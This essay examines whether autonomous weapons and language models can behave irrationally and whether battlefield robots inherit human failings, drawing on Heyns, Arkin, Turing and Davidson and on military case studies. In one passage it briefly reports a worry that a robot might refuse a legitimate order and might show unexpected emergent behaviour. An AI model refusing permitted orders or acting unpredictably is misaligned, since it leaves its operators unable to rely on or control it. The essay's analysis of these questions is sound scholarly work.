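# Whether machines can be made to behave irrationally, and whether battlefield robots inherit human failings

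## The claim that robots will not fail as soldiers do

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, examined them for the UN Human Rights Council in the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He asked states to suspend some of the work on such weapons and proposed a panel to draft a common policy. Part of the debate, then as now, was about how robots compare with soldiers, who panic, hate, tire and take revenge. Supporters of autonomous weapons had been saying for some years that a robot would do none of this and would therefore break the laws of war less often.

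In paragraph 54, Heyns conceded to the supporters that the machines would typically not act out of "revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear". Nor would they make civilians suffer on purpose, for example by torture, "unless specifically programmed to do so". Heyns wrote in paragraph 55 that humans are fallible but might at least have common sense, a grasp of the larger picture, an understanding of why people act as they do, compassion and intuition, which robots definitely do not have. Heyns also doubted whether a robot could tell a legal order from an illegal one.

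The exception for programming implies that people could write cruelty into a machine, which raises the question of whether they could also write in a bias, or something that looks like panic from the outside. The exception also rests on the assumption that programming is the only source of such behaviour. Whether it could arise without anyone specifying it is a separate question, and a more pressing one now that developers train so many systems on examples.

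If robots did lack these human failings, their conduct might become safer or more predictable, but not necessarily both. An officer knows that frightened recruits in an ambush tend to shoot too early and too much, which is dangerous but predictable. A machine might hold its fire in the same ambush, then attack a bus an hour later because low sun has changed how the bus's windows look. That machine may kill fewer people over a whole war, even though nobody on the road could have predicted the attack.

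Panic, anger and fear, which are on Heyns's list, are feelings, and it is hard to see how a gun turret could have them. Prejudice, also on the list, need not involve any feeling. A machine that classes men from one region as threats more readily than men from another treats them unequally, whether or not it feels anything. A machine can also behave as a frightened person might, for example by firing too soon because someone set its threshold too low.

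### Three views of where the failures come from

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) set out the optimistic view in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research. On this view, robots would be immune to sleep deprivation, fatigue and low morale. They would be "unaffected by the emotions, adrenaline, and stress" that lead soldiers to overreact or to commit atrocities, such as killings to avenge dead comrades. Because they would watch constantly, they might even deter the soldiers beside them from committing crimes. Lin and colleagues follow the roboticist Ronald Arkin in asking only that a robot do better than people, not that it be infallible, and they think this a low standard given how often soldiers break the rules. Heyns reported that supporters of such weapons use the same standard, and added that human conduct is "not always a very high standard".

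Others answer that machines inherit failings from the people who make and use them. A weapon has only the purposes people give it. Designers decide what counts as a threat, other people collect and label the training examples, and commanders choose where and against whom to use the weapon. Any of these people may be careless, prejudiced or vengeful. On this view the machine reproduces their failings, which are harder to notice because it shows no emotion. Heyns's own account gives this argument some support. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, Heyns wrote, people remain in a "wider loop" in which they programme the ultimate goals and decide when to switch the weapon on.

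Still others expect machines to fail in ways of their own. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that trained systems respond to very many features of their surroundings and can exploit openings their designers never foresaw, so nobody can fully predict or explain their choices in advance. Before the present technology existed, Heyns cited concerns that the open-ended rules of war, combined with the complexity of a battlefield, might produce undesired and unexpected behaviour with deadly results, but added that people also launch attacks based on a flawed understanding of the circumstances.

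One person can hold all three views at once. Lin and colleagues argue for the unemotional robot and, a page later, list serious malfunction and "emergent, unexpected behavior" among their worries. The disagreement is about how far each view holds, and evidence can help settle it. If machines mostly escape human failings, the mistakes that soldiers make under stress should become rarer when machines take over. If machines mostly inherit those failings, their errors should resemble those of the people who built, taught and commanded them, and investigators should be able to trace the link. Errors peculiar to machines should appear in situations that give people no trouble.

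### What an autonomous weapon is, and where the human stands

The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which campaigned to ban the weapons, already shared the definition that Heyns used in 2013. Its exact scope is still disputed. Tan calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). No treaty settles the meaning either. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

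The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. When the readings match a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what it will strike, when or where. An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. A landmine counts as one because it goes off when something presses on it, with no further human decision.

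People still have a hand in the choice of target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how the work is usually divided. An operator specifies a category, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the system searches an area for members of it. From here on, "operator" means a person who activates or supervises a military system or acts on its output, as distinct from the designer who built it. The *Rolling Text* (2025), from the expert group that debates these weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still fits this description if people set its parameters. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's final session of 2026, the chair recorded two further understandings,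 that a system is judged by what it is capable of, whatever its designers intended, and that a weapon that picks its own objects within a class set by people is still autonomous.

Specialists describe how involved humans are in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses something, computes a response and acts.

- With a human *in* the loop, nothing fires until a person approves. Remotely piloted drones work this way. So did Taranis, a British prototype on Heyns's list, which could search for and identify enemies but needed authorisation to attack them.
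- With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, runs from search to the check that it has destroyed its target without operator input during the engagement, as Sari notes. The ICRC describes guns of this kind as supervised by people who can cancel or suspend an attack.
- With a human *out* of the loop, nobody watches or can step in. Heyns applied the term to fully autonomous weapons, and wrote in 2013 that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Heyns listed Harpy, an Israeli "fire-and-forget" weapon that finds and destroys radar transmitters, only among systems then in use with some degree of autonomy.

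The boundaries between having a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop are less firm than the terms suggest. Heyns pointed out that a supervisor may have a few nanoseconds to object and no practical access to the information the machine acted on. A supervisor who is nominally on the loop is then effectively out of it. The same machine can also be switched from one arrangement to another. The guard robots that Samsung supplied for the border between the two Koreas had human operators and an "automatic mode".

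Heyns also distinguished automatic machines, such as household appliances, which work in structured and predictable settings, from autonomous ones, which work in open and changing surroundings. An autonomous machine's actions, like those of people, may therefore be unpredictable, especially when it meets other autonomous machines. Heyns warned against reading free will or moral agency into the word "autonomous".

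### Written rules, training and language models

How a machine could acquire a human failing depends on how people built it. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote. For example, an engineer might specify that a ship's gun should fire at any object that approaches above a certain speed on a path that will pass within a certain distance of the ship. If the gun fires at the wrong thing, someone can in principle find the line of code responsible, though this may take a long time in a large program.

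A trained system gets its behaviour by adjustment. A target recogniser, the software that labels what a drone's camera sees, starts as a large collection of more or less random numbers. A training program feeds in a picture that a person has labelled "tank" or "truck", compares the output with the label, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. After a great many repetitions, the recogniser labels new pictures well, provided they resemble the old ones. Nobody has written down what a tank looks like, and it is hard to work out from the numbers. Developers can also train a system by letting it act in a simulation and strengthening whatever earned a high score. Many machines combine training with written rules, so that a trained recogniser's output feeds into a rule such as "attack only inside this area, and only above this level of confidence".

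Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the average penalty. Because people wrote most of the text, a model that predicts it well must reproduce much of how people write, including how they argue and what they get wrong.

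A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it. They train it further on a much smaller set of requests with good answers, then usually adjust it towards answers that people or other models preferred in comparisons. Fine-tuning can also fit a model to a special purpose, such as military staff work. It shapes how the model behaves, but it starts from what the model learned in pretraining.

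### Three routes from people to machines

Written rules are the most direct way for human failings to enter a robot. Heyns's robot programmed to torture would be an example, but an engineer could also write in a fault without recognising it as one. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that any man near a checkpoint after dark is a likely attacker. A soldier with the same prejudice may hesitate over an old man with a lamp, but a robot applying the rule would make no such exception unless somebody had written it in.

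Human failings can also enter a robot less visibly, through its training data. Suppose developers train a system to match the decisions of soldiers in recorded firefights, and in many of those recordings frightened soldiers fired too early. The system will tend to fire too early as well, even though it has no fear, because training reproduces the effect of fear on the soldiers' decisions. People who label pictures for training can pass on their assumptions in the same way.

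The remaining route for human failings is through a robot's orders and use, even if the machine works perfectly. A commander bent on revenge can send a weapon that has no such motive into a crowded district, or define its targets so broadly that they include half the population. An operator can approve a machine's suggestions without checking them. Heyns's doubt about illegal orders applies here, because a soldier can sometimes recognise and refuse such an order. Lin and colleagues listed the opposite worry, that a robot might refuse a legitimate order.

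The remedy depends on how the fault entered the system. A fault in the rules or training data is present in every copy of the software, and removing it means changing the software. A fault in the orders lies with the person who gave them, and better software may not correct it.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

The autonomous weapons that have been in service longest have narrow uses. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene, though it sees these limits loosening. Drones are changing faster, and both Russia and Ukraine fly drones with artificial intelligence, as Kakissis reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), describes software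 that helps drones navigate and recognise targets under radio jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. However, Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites cases in which drones have already killed with no human in control.

Other systems only advise. More than 100,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which gathers battlefield data and helps staff find targets (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT and Grok to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) describes early deployments of language models tuned for military work.

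A drone's recogniser is trained on labelled pictures and has no opinions about the enemy to pass on. Its likely errors are visual, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank, and no one can correct them once the radio link is lost. A chatbot that summarises reports for an analyst is trained on a vast body of human writing, so human habits of judgement are much more likely to show in its answers. It fires no weapons, so the harm it can do depends on how the analyst, and the officer who reads the analyst's report, use those answers.

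## Malfunction, mistake and irrationality

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. He then answered objections to the idea that a machine could do well at it. One objection was that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could set some sums and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine could get sums wrong on purpose, but he thought the objection came from confusing two kinds of mistake.

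Errors of functioning come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine depart from its design. Philosophers usually leave them out by discussing "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition cannot make errors of this kind. Errors of conclusion arise only when people attach a meaning to a machine's output. A machine in perfect order can repeatedly type "0 = 1", which is an error if people read the output as equations. Turing's less perverse example was a machine that draws conclusions by induction, generalising from the cases it has met. This method is bound to give a wrong result occasionally, including when people use it. Turing remarked that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

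A trained system generalises from examples, so Turing's remark about induction applies to it directly. Suppose a drone attacks a tractor. If the drone's lens was cracked, this was a malfunction, and a technician can find the crack and replace the lens. But if the lens was sound and the recogniser scored the tractor 0.93 for "tank", no part is broken, and the score is wrong only because people read it as a statement about what is in the field.

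Turing's distinction is harder to apply when the design itself is in doubt. If a programmer types 500 metres instead of 50, the hardware does what the program specifies, so it makes no error of functioning in Turing's sense, but the weapon does not do what the programmer meant. A trained system's behaviour has even less to be compared with, because nobody wrote down what should count as a tank.

### Standards that an agent can break

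Malfunctions and mistakes need not involve irrationality. In *Problems of Rationality*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) illustrates this with a mistake of his own. Coming home from work at Princeton one warm afternoon, he found a neighbour's wife in the house. Her being there was not unusual, but he was surprised when she offered him a drink. The furniture had also been moved, and some of it looked new. Davidson attributed the drink to kindness and the furniture to his own wife's habit of rearranging it. He realised he had walked into the house next door only when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own.

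When Davidson was in the wrong house, his belief that he was at home was false. But he argues that no factual belief is irrational by itself, however odd it looks to others. Someone who buys a lottery ticket convinced that it will win may have inside information. The conviction is irrational only if the buyer also believes that the ticket has one chance in many of winning. Davidson could be criticized for his pattern of thinking in the wrong house, because he kept inventing strange explanations without considering another hypothesis, as he himself held a person should in that situation.

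Irrationality is choice or inference that breaks a standard of reasoning, given the agent's own aims and information. The definition does not cover the aims themselves. Davidson sees no puzzle in a climber who weighs all the dangers and still attempts Everest without oxygen. Likewise, a commander who wants revenge and plans it carefully may be wicked without being irrational.

One standard of rationality is that preferences should be consistent. Davidson imagines a tenant choosing between a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium-sized one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant prefers the large house to the medium one because the difference in rent is modest, and the medium to the small for the same reason. But the tenant also prefers the small house to the large one because it is $400 cheaper, so the preferences are circular.

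Suppose the tenant has the small house and will pay a $10 fee to exchange any house for one that he likes better. An agent offers the medium house, and the tenant pays $10. The agent offers the large house, and the tenant pays another $10. Then the agent offers the small house, which the tenant prefers to the large one, and collects a third $10. The tenant is back in the small house at the same rent, but he is $30 poorer, and each further round would cost him another $30.

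Davidson admits that such arguments need many questionable assumptions. Here the agent must offer one exchange at a time, and the tenant must not see the next offer coming. Davidson also imagines the tenant replying that he would take the large house if all three were available, because he prefers the small house to it only when the medium one is off the market. Davidson found it hard to explain why that would be irrational. The tenant's circular preferences expose him to loss, but whether he loses depends on who he deals with.

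The laws of probability supply another standard. Under one of these laws, two events together cannot be more probable than either alone. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how several disciplines define rationality, cites the best-known breach of this law, the conjunction fallacy described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An intelligence analyst commits it by putting the chance of an attack tonight at 20 per cent, and the chance of an attack tonight preceded by shelling of the bridge at 30 per cent. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because every night with shelling and then an attack is also a night with an attack, but the added detail makes the story sound more convincing.

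This too can cost money. At those odds the analyst should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if both the shelling and the attack happen, and to sell for $20 a ticket that pays $100 if the attack happens. These two trades leave the analyst $10 down. The loss stays at $10 if there is no attack, because neither ticket pays, or if both events happen, because the payments cancel. If the attack comes without the shelling, the analyst loses $110. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

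People can also fail to act on their own best judgement. Davidson borrows an example from Freud, in which a man stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge, then worries on the tram home that it may stick out and hurt somebody. In Davidson's version, he decides that, all things considered, going back is not worth the time and trouble, and goes back anyway. He has a reason to go back, since he wants to remove a danger, but he has already judged it weaker than his reasons not to. Aristotle called this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Similarly, a person can judge that the evidence as a whole favours one hypothesis and still believe another.

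### When a shortcut is sensible

Nobody has the time or memory to meet these standards in every decision. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, centred his work on this problem, and won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on how people and organisations decide. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes account of the limits of the decision-maker's knowledge and computing capacity. Gathering information takes time and resources, and nobody can know all the consequences of a decision, so people "satisfice", as Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains. They do as well as they think possible, partly by using rules of thumb. Often they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that qualifies. An officer who must site a field hospital before dark looks for a road, water and some cover, and stops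 at the first place that has them. Stopping there is not irrational, even though there may be a better site ten kilometres on.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe several notions of machine rationality that the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguished. Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A machine with calculative rationality would find that action eventually, but perhaps too late. Bounded optimality requires only that a machine do at least as well as any other could with the same computing resources.

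The difference between a mistake and irrationality matters in air defence. Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds. A full analysis of the radar track would be right 99 times in 100, but it takes 90 seconds, which is too long to save the ship. A simple rule about speed and heading is right 95 times in 100 and takes two seconds. A navy that installs the rule should expect it to be wrong about five times in 100. Each error would be a mistake in Turing's sense, but it would not show that choosing the rule was irrational.

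Psychologists have argued for decades about how far this excuse applies, in a dispute sometimes called the "rationality wars". Researchers in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman emphasise that people often do not reason by the rules of logic and probability. Gerd Gigerenzer and others answer that people's methods are rational given their limits. Both sides accept that shortcuts can work very well in settings like those in which they arose. The ship's rule might be excellent in the open ocean and dangerous in a strait full of airliners. If the officers know that the ship is entering the strait and have a day to change the rule, lack of time no longer excuses keeping it.

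### Whether only a thinker can be irrational

Davidson thinks that anything without beliefs or desires, such as a river that floods a village, is neither rational nor irrational, because irrationality is "a failure within the house of reason". The argument starts from what gives a belief its content. Someone who thinks it is about to rain, and wants to stay dry, will tend to pick up an umbrella. If a supposed belief about rain had no such connections to the person's actions and other beliefs, there would be no reason to call it a belief about rain. Similarly, nobody could think that a piece of ice was melting without many true beliefs about water, cold and solidity.

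Davidson concludes that anything with beliefs must be largely consistent, and that irrationality can only appear as a departure from a mostly rational background. As a creature's contradictions accumulate, an observer has less and less basis for saying what it believes, and therefore for calling it irrational. This limits how irrational anything could be. It is less clear where the limit lies, and Davidson himself says there is no definite list of the principles that a thinker must respect.

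Davidson applied these ideas to computers in 1990. He thought computers played chess only in a metaphorical sense, because playing chess requires wanting to win, or at least understanding what winning is, and nothing can have one desire without having many. Similarly, he held that a computer that gave the departure time of a flight from Turin did not know what a flight was or where Turin was. But he saw no certain reason in principle why an artefact could not think. It would need many connected beliefs and desires, and it would need to have learned from dealing with the world. Language models can now discuss flights and Turin at length, so missing background information is no longer much of an objection. It remains doubtful whether learning mainly from text counts as the right sort of dealing with the world.

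Two groups of philosophers have recently drawn opposite conclusions from the link between thought and rationality. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT does not think, because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT, if it thought, would not be, since it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain the charge about evidence as follows. Any beliefs the model started from would be about which words tend to follow which, and such beliefs do not support conclusions about the world. That last step is questionable, because if people mostly write what is true, patterns in their writing are some indirect evidence about the world.

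Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise, that a thinker must be rational. They argue that to be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, and that making any inference, even an incorrect one, is thinking, so anything irrational thinks. They point out that a mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework does not conclude that the pupil made no inference. They also imagine a lioness that has learned to attack giraffes when deep sand traps their legs. One morning she attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow, and the giraffe kicks her in the head. She has still made a judgment about the situation, though a bad one.

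This does not prove that language models think. To show that a model was irrational in this sense, someone would first have to show that it made inferences, which is the point at issue. Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models make inferences. They suggest that the models, if they think at all, are *arational*, meaning that one thought merely sets off another by association and rationality does not apply. Their human example is a person who falls ill after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, and afterwards feels sick at the smell. Telling this person that poison on the fish caused the illness does not stop the nausea. The link weakens only if the person smells the dish many times without falling ill, or if something pleasant comes to accompany the smell.

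They argue that developers change language models in just these ways. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". After enough training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together, it will stop doing so. Fine-tuning on human ratings works more like a pleasant or unpleasant association, since a low score makes the model less likely to give that answer in future.

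Conversation is the hard case for this view. If someone types that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, then asks what goes with 4, the model can answer 9. It appears to have found a rule (double the number and add one) and applied it. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that any beliefs the model had would be in its stored numbers, which do not change during a chat. On their account, nothing a user types can become a belief, and without a belief the model has no reason to act on. This seems too quick, because a person who holds three pairs of numbers in mind for a moment, works out the fourth and forgets them all has still reasoned. Perhaps the model's temporary processing of the conversation plays a similar part. The matter is unsettled, and Gottlieb and colleagues themselves say only that their conclusion is "probably" right.

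### Irrationality as a description of behaviour

Engineers don't need an answer to do their work. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish rational reasoning, which is correct inference, from rational behaviour, which is acting for the best expected outcome. Behaviour is usually easier to check because observers can see it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson similarly proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy. On this deflationary view, we can call a pattern of choices "irrational" without claiming anything about a mind.

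A machine can have circular preferences like the tenant's. Suppose three engineers each write one rule for a drone. The first rule ranks a missile launcher above a radar, the second a radar above a truck, and the third a truck above a launcher. The drone compares its current target with one other object at a time and turns towards whichever ranks higher. It will leave the launcher for the truck, the truck for the radar and the radar for the launcher, until it runs out of fuel. No part has failed and the drone has recognised every object correctly, but its choices defeat any purpose the engineers could have had in ranking targets.

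A defender of the behavioural view would therefore reject the first step in Gottlieb and colleagues' argument, that irrationality always consists in making incorrect inferences. On this view, the drone has broken a standard for choices whether or not anything in it counts as inference. Much of the testing of language models takes this approach. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, for example, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give models questionnaires and games from research on people and score the answers.

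The behavioural view has its own difficulty, because an observer has to know what the behaviour is for. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use the term "perceived irrationality" for cases in which an agent looks irrational only because the observer has its goal wrong. They distinguish this from behaviour that would be a poor choice whatever the goal. Many systems that learn by reward sometimes act at random to discover better actions. A single random action would look senseless to an observer, though it may improve the system's results in the long run. Observers can also be wrong about the behaviour itself. If radar noise makes a drone that is flying normally seem to double back, the apparent turn is not evidence of the drone's aims.

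Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think that the goals a language model is trained on often differ from those by which people judge it. In pretraining, a false or contradictory sentence may be an excellent prediction, because people write such sentences. Readers then judge the output as they would a person's speech and call it irrational, although the model has done what its training rewarded. This is a fair defence of a model that only continues text, but a weaker one of a model that developers have tuned to give accurate answers and sold to a military staff for that purpose. If that model contradicts itself, its answer is inaccurate, whatever the training rewarded.

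Words taken from human psychology can also suggest more than the evidence supports. In *Machine Mirages*, Tembine (2025) argues that terms such as "delusion" and "hallucination" lose their stable meaning when people apply them to machines, and asks for a precise definition of each failure. From here on, "irrational" describes behaviour or output that breaks a stated standard, given the machine's assigned aim and the information available to it. This definition leaves open whether the machine thinks.

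### Four cases

A landmine has malfunctioned if it explodes because its spring has rusted through, but it has worked as designed if it explodes under a child. In the second case it has also made an error of conclusion, by Turing's definition, only if people treat the explosion as meaning "enemy here". It has not behaved irrationally in any sense, because it can respond to pressure in only one way and has no options to rank or evidence to weigh. Davidson would class it as a blind force, which is non-rational. The people who laid it beside a school may have been mistaken, irrational or cruel.

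A heat-seeking missile that steers towards a burning truck instead of an aircraft may have a broken sensor, but more probably its sensor works and the truck is hotter. In that case the missile makes an error of conclusion, since its designers meant a strong heat signal to indicate an engine. But a missile that can measure only heat has done the best it could with its information, and treating hot things as engines is a reasonable shortcut in an empty sky. If the missile also had a camera, and its program used only the heat reading even though the camera software had identified the truck with near certainty, it would be irrational in the behavioural sense, because it would be ignoring evidence it already had.

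A chess program can lose without making an error, because the opponent may have had the better position from the start. It can also lose because it cannot examine every continuation before its time runs out, which is an example of bounded rationality. If its own calculation rates one move as clearly best but a damaged memory chip makes it play another, it has malfunctioned. If it plays the other move because it contains a rule that sometimes overrides the calculation, the result resembles weakness of will, at least from the outside. Even this is not irrational if the owner has set the program to let a child win. Davidson would reject the comparison with weakness of will, because he thinks that such a program has no wish to win and so no judgement to act against.

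The **soldier who fires in panic** is the hardest of the four cases. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint shoots at a car with a family inside. If the soldier had one second to decide and saw what looked like a rifle barrel, the shot was a mistake, and perhaps a reasonable one. If the soldier had judged the car harmless and thought it best to hold fire, but shot anyway to end an unbearable fear, the shot showed weakness of will, which Davidson would call irrational. Fear might also have closed the soldier's finger on the trigger before any decision. Davidson calls this the Medea Principle, after the mother in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to kill her children. The passion acts on the person like an outside force, so the shot is not an intentional action. The most extreme panic is therefore not irrational in Davidson's sense, but it is in the behavioural sense, because the soldier had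 the information and the aim that should have prevented the shot.

A helmet camera recording might look the same in all of these cases, and also if a robot had stood at the checkpoint with its firing threshold set too low. But that robot would have followed its rule exactly and been mistaken only about the car.

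## Whether a machine without emotions avoids soldiers' failings

A robot with a badly set firing threshold may shoot as early as a frightened soldier, but an engineer can reset a threshold, and nobody can do that to fear. Much of the case for armed robots rests on this difference. Its best-known advocate is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues as follows:

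1. Anger, fear and stress cause many of the wrongs that soldiers commit in battle.
2. Engineers can build robots without emotions that cloud their judgment.
3. Robots need not protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when they are unsure of a target.
4. Robots could therefore come to obey the laws of war better than people do, and fewer civilians would die.

Arkin adds that robots could have better sensors, combine information faster than any person, and report crimes by the soldiers beside them. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". But he expects robots to do better only in narrow situations, working alongside soldiers, and "not soon and not easily". He also supported the moratorium Heyns proposed.

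Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, that machines lack emotions, but it proves little alone. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) quotes a Pentagon official who praised robots because they do not get hungry, feel afraid or forget their orders. Noel Sharkey, a British professor of artificial intelligence and robotics who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, replied that the same is true of a landmine and his washing machine. The argument therefore depends on how many battlefield wrongs come from emotion and whether a machine without emotions could commit the same wrongs for other reasons.

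### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence is a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office. A mental health team questioned troops in Iraq between August and October 2006, and 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines replied anonymously. According to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), this was the first time such a team had examined the troops' ethical behaviour, and it did so to improve their training.

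About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed, either to save a comrade or to obtain important information about insurgents. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. On some questions, soldiers and marines differed:

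| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

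The survey also linked mistreatment to emotion. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Soldiers who had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental health problem were also nearly twice as likely to do so. Ethical violations were more common among soldiers who had lost a team member.

These figures only partly support Arkin's first premise. Suppose half the troops were angry, and 13 per cent of the angry ones and 7 per cent of the calm ones mistreated someone, which gives the overall rate of 10 per cent. If all of them had behaved like the calm ones, mistreatment would have fallen by less than a third. Even that estimate assumes that anger caused the difference, but heavy fighting may have caused both the anger and the mistreatment. Other findings have little to do with emotion. A third of the marines and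 more than a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their superiors had clearly told them not to mistreat noncombatants, which suggests poor leadership.

Experiments give better evidence that stress itself impairs performance. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, collected many of them in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). In one, experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse from superiors. Their vigilance, reaction time, reasoning and memory declined more than they would have from alcohol intoxication. In another, anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. When researchers made police officers anxious and had them decide whether to shoot suspects, the officers' errors almost doubled,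 and they shot about one in five of the suspects who were surrendering.

Some of this harm has physical causes, such as lack of sleep, rather than emotional ones. Heller cites a study in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. A robot needs no sleep, so this evidence also favours Arkin's conclusion, though for a different reason from the one in his first premise.

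### What changes when the shooter has nothing to lose

Even a calm soldier who wants to live has a reason to shoot early, so Arkin's third premise does not depend on emotion either. Suppose someone on a roof is holding what might be a rifle. Let *p* be the probability that it is a rifle and that the person is about to fire it, *C* the harm done by shooting a civilian, and *L* the harm done if a gunman fires first. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C* from shooting and *p* × *L* from waiting. A soldier who wants to minimise harm will therefore shoot only if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

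A soldier who values a civilian's life as much as his own will shoot once the probability that the person he faces is a gunman passes 50 per cent. If only a robot is at risk, and losing it counts as a hundredth of a life, the probability must pass 99 per cent. The laws of war do not reduce to this calculation, but it shows why a machine that nobody minds losing could wait until it was more certain. Arkin writes that such robots could "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant", which soldiers learn to do but sometimes find difficult.

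The advantage disappears when the robot is protecting people. If it is escorting ten soldiers who would all die in an ambush, *L* is ten lives, and under the same rule it shoots once *p* passes 9 per cent. It would fire sooner than the soldier on his own, even though it feels no fear. A commander who has few robots left may also be less willing to sacrifice one than Arkin assumes.

### The airliner and the expected attack

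In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin cites the view that "scenario fulfillment" was partly to blame, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into a story they already believe and to distort or ignore whatever contradicts it. He says robots need not be vulnerable to it.

The details seem to support his view. According to an analysis that Heller cites, the captain had tentatively concluded that the aircraft was hostile, and he disregarded the possibility that it was civilian even though the crew raised it more than once. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but its operators ignored this. However, measuring altitude is much easier than working out what an aircraft is and what its pilot intends.

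Stress may have made the error on the *Vincennes* more likely, but people also make this kind of error when nobody is in danger. Heller describes a simulator study in which naval air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions, and remembered more of it. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. In another experiment, operators of the Patriot air-defence system made a related error by relying more on misleading information if it came early in an aircraft's track. Under the laws of probability, the order in which independent clues arrive should not affect the conclusion.

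The drone strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in Afghanistan in 2021 is a similar case from real operations. The American military expected the Islamic State group to launch a suicide attack from a particular place, in a particular make and model of car. The drone's operators may have been under pressure, but they were not in the car's path. The Air Force general who investigated the strike said confirmation bias led them to overlook signs that the car they were watching was not the one they expected.

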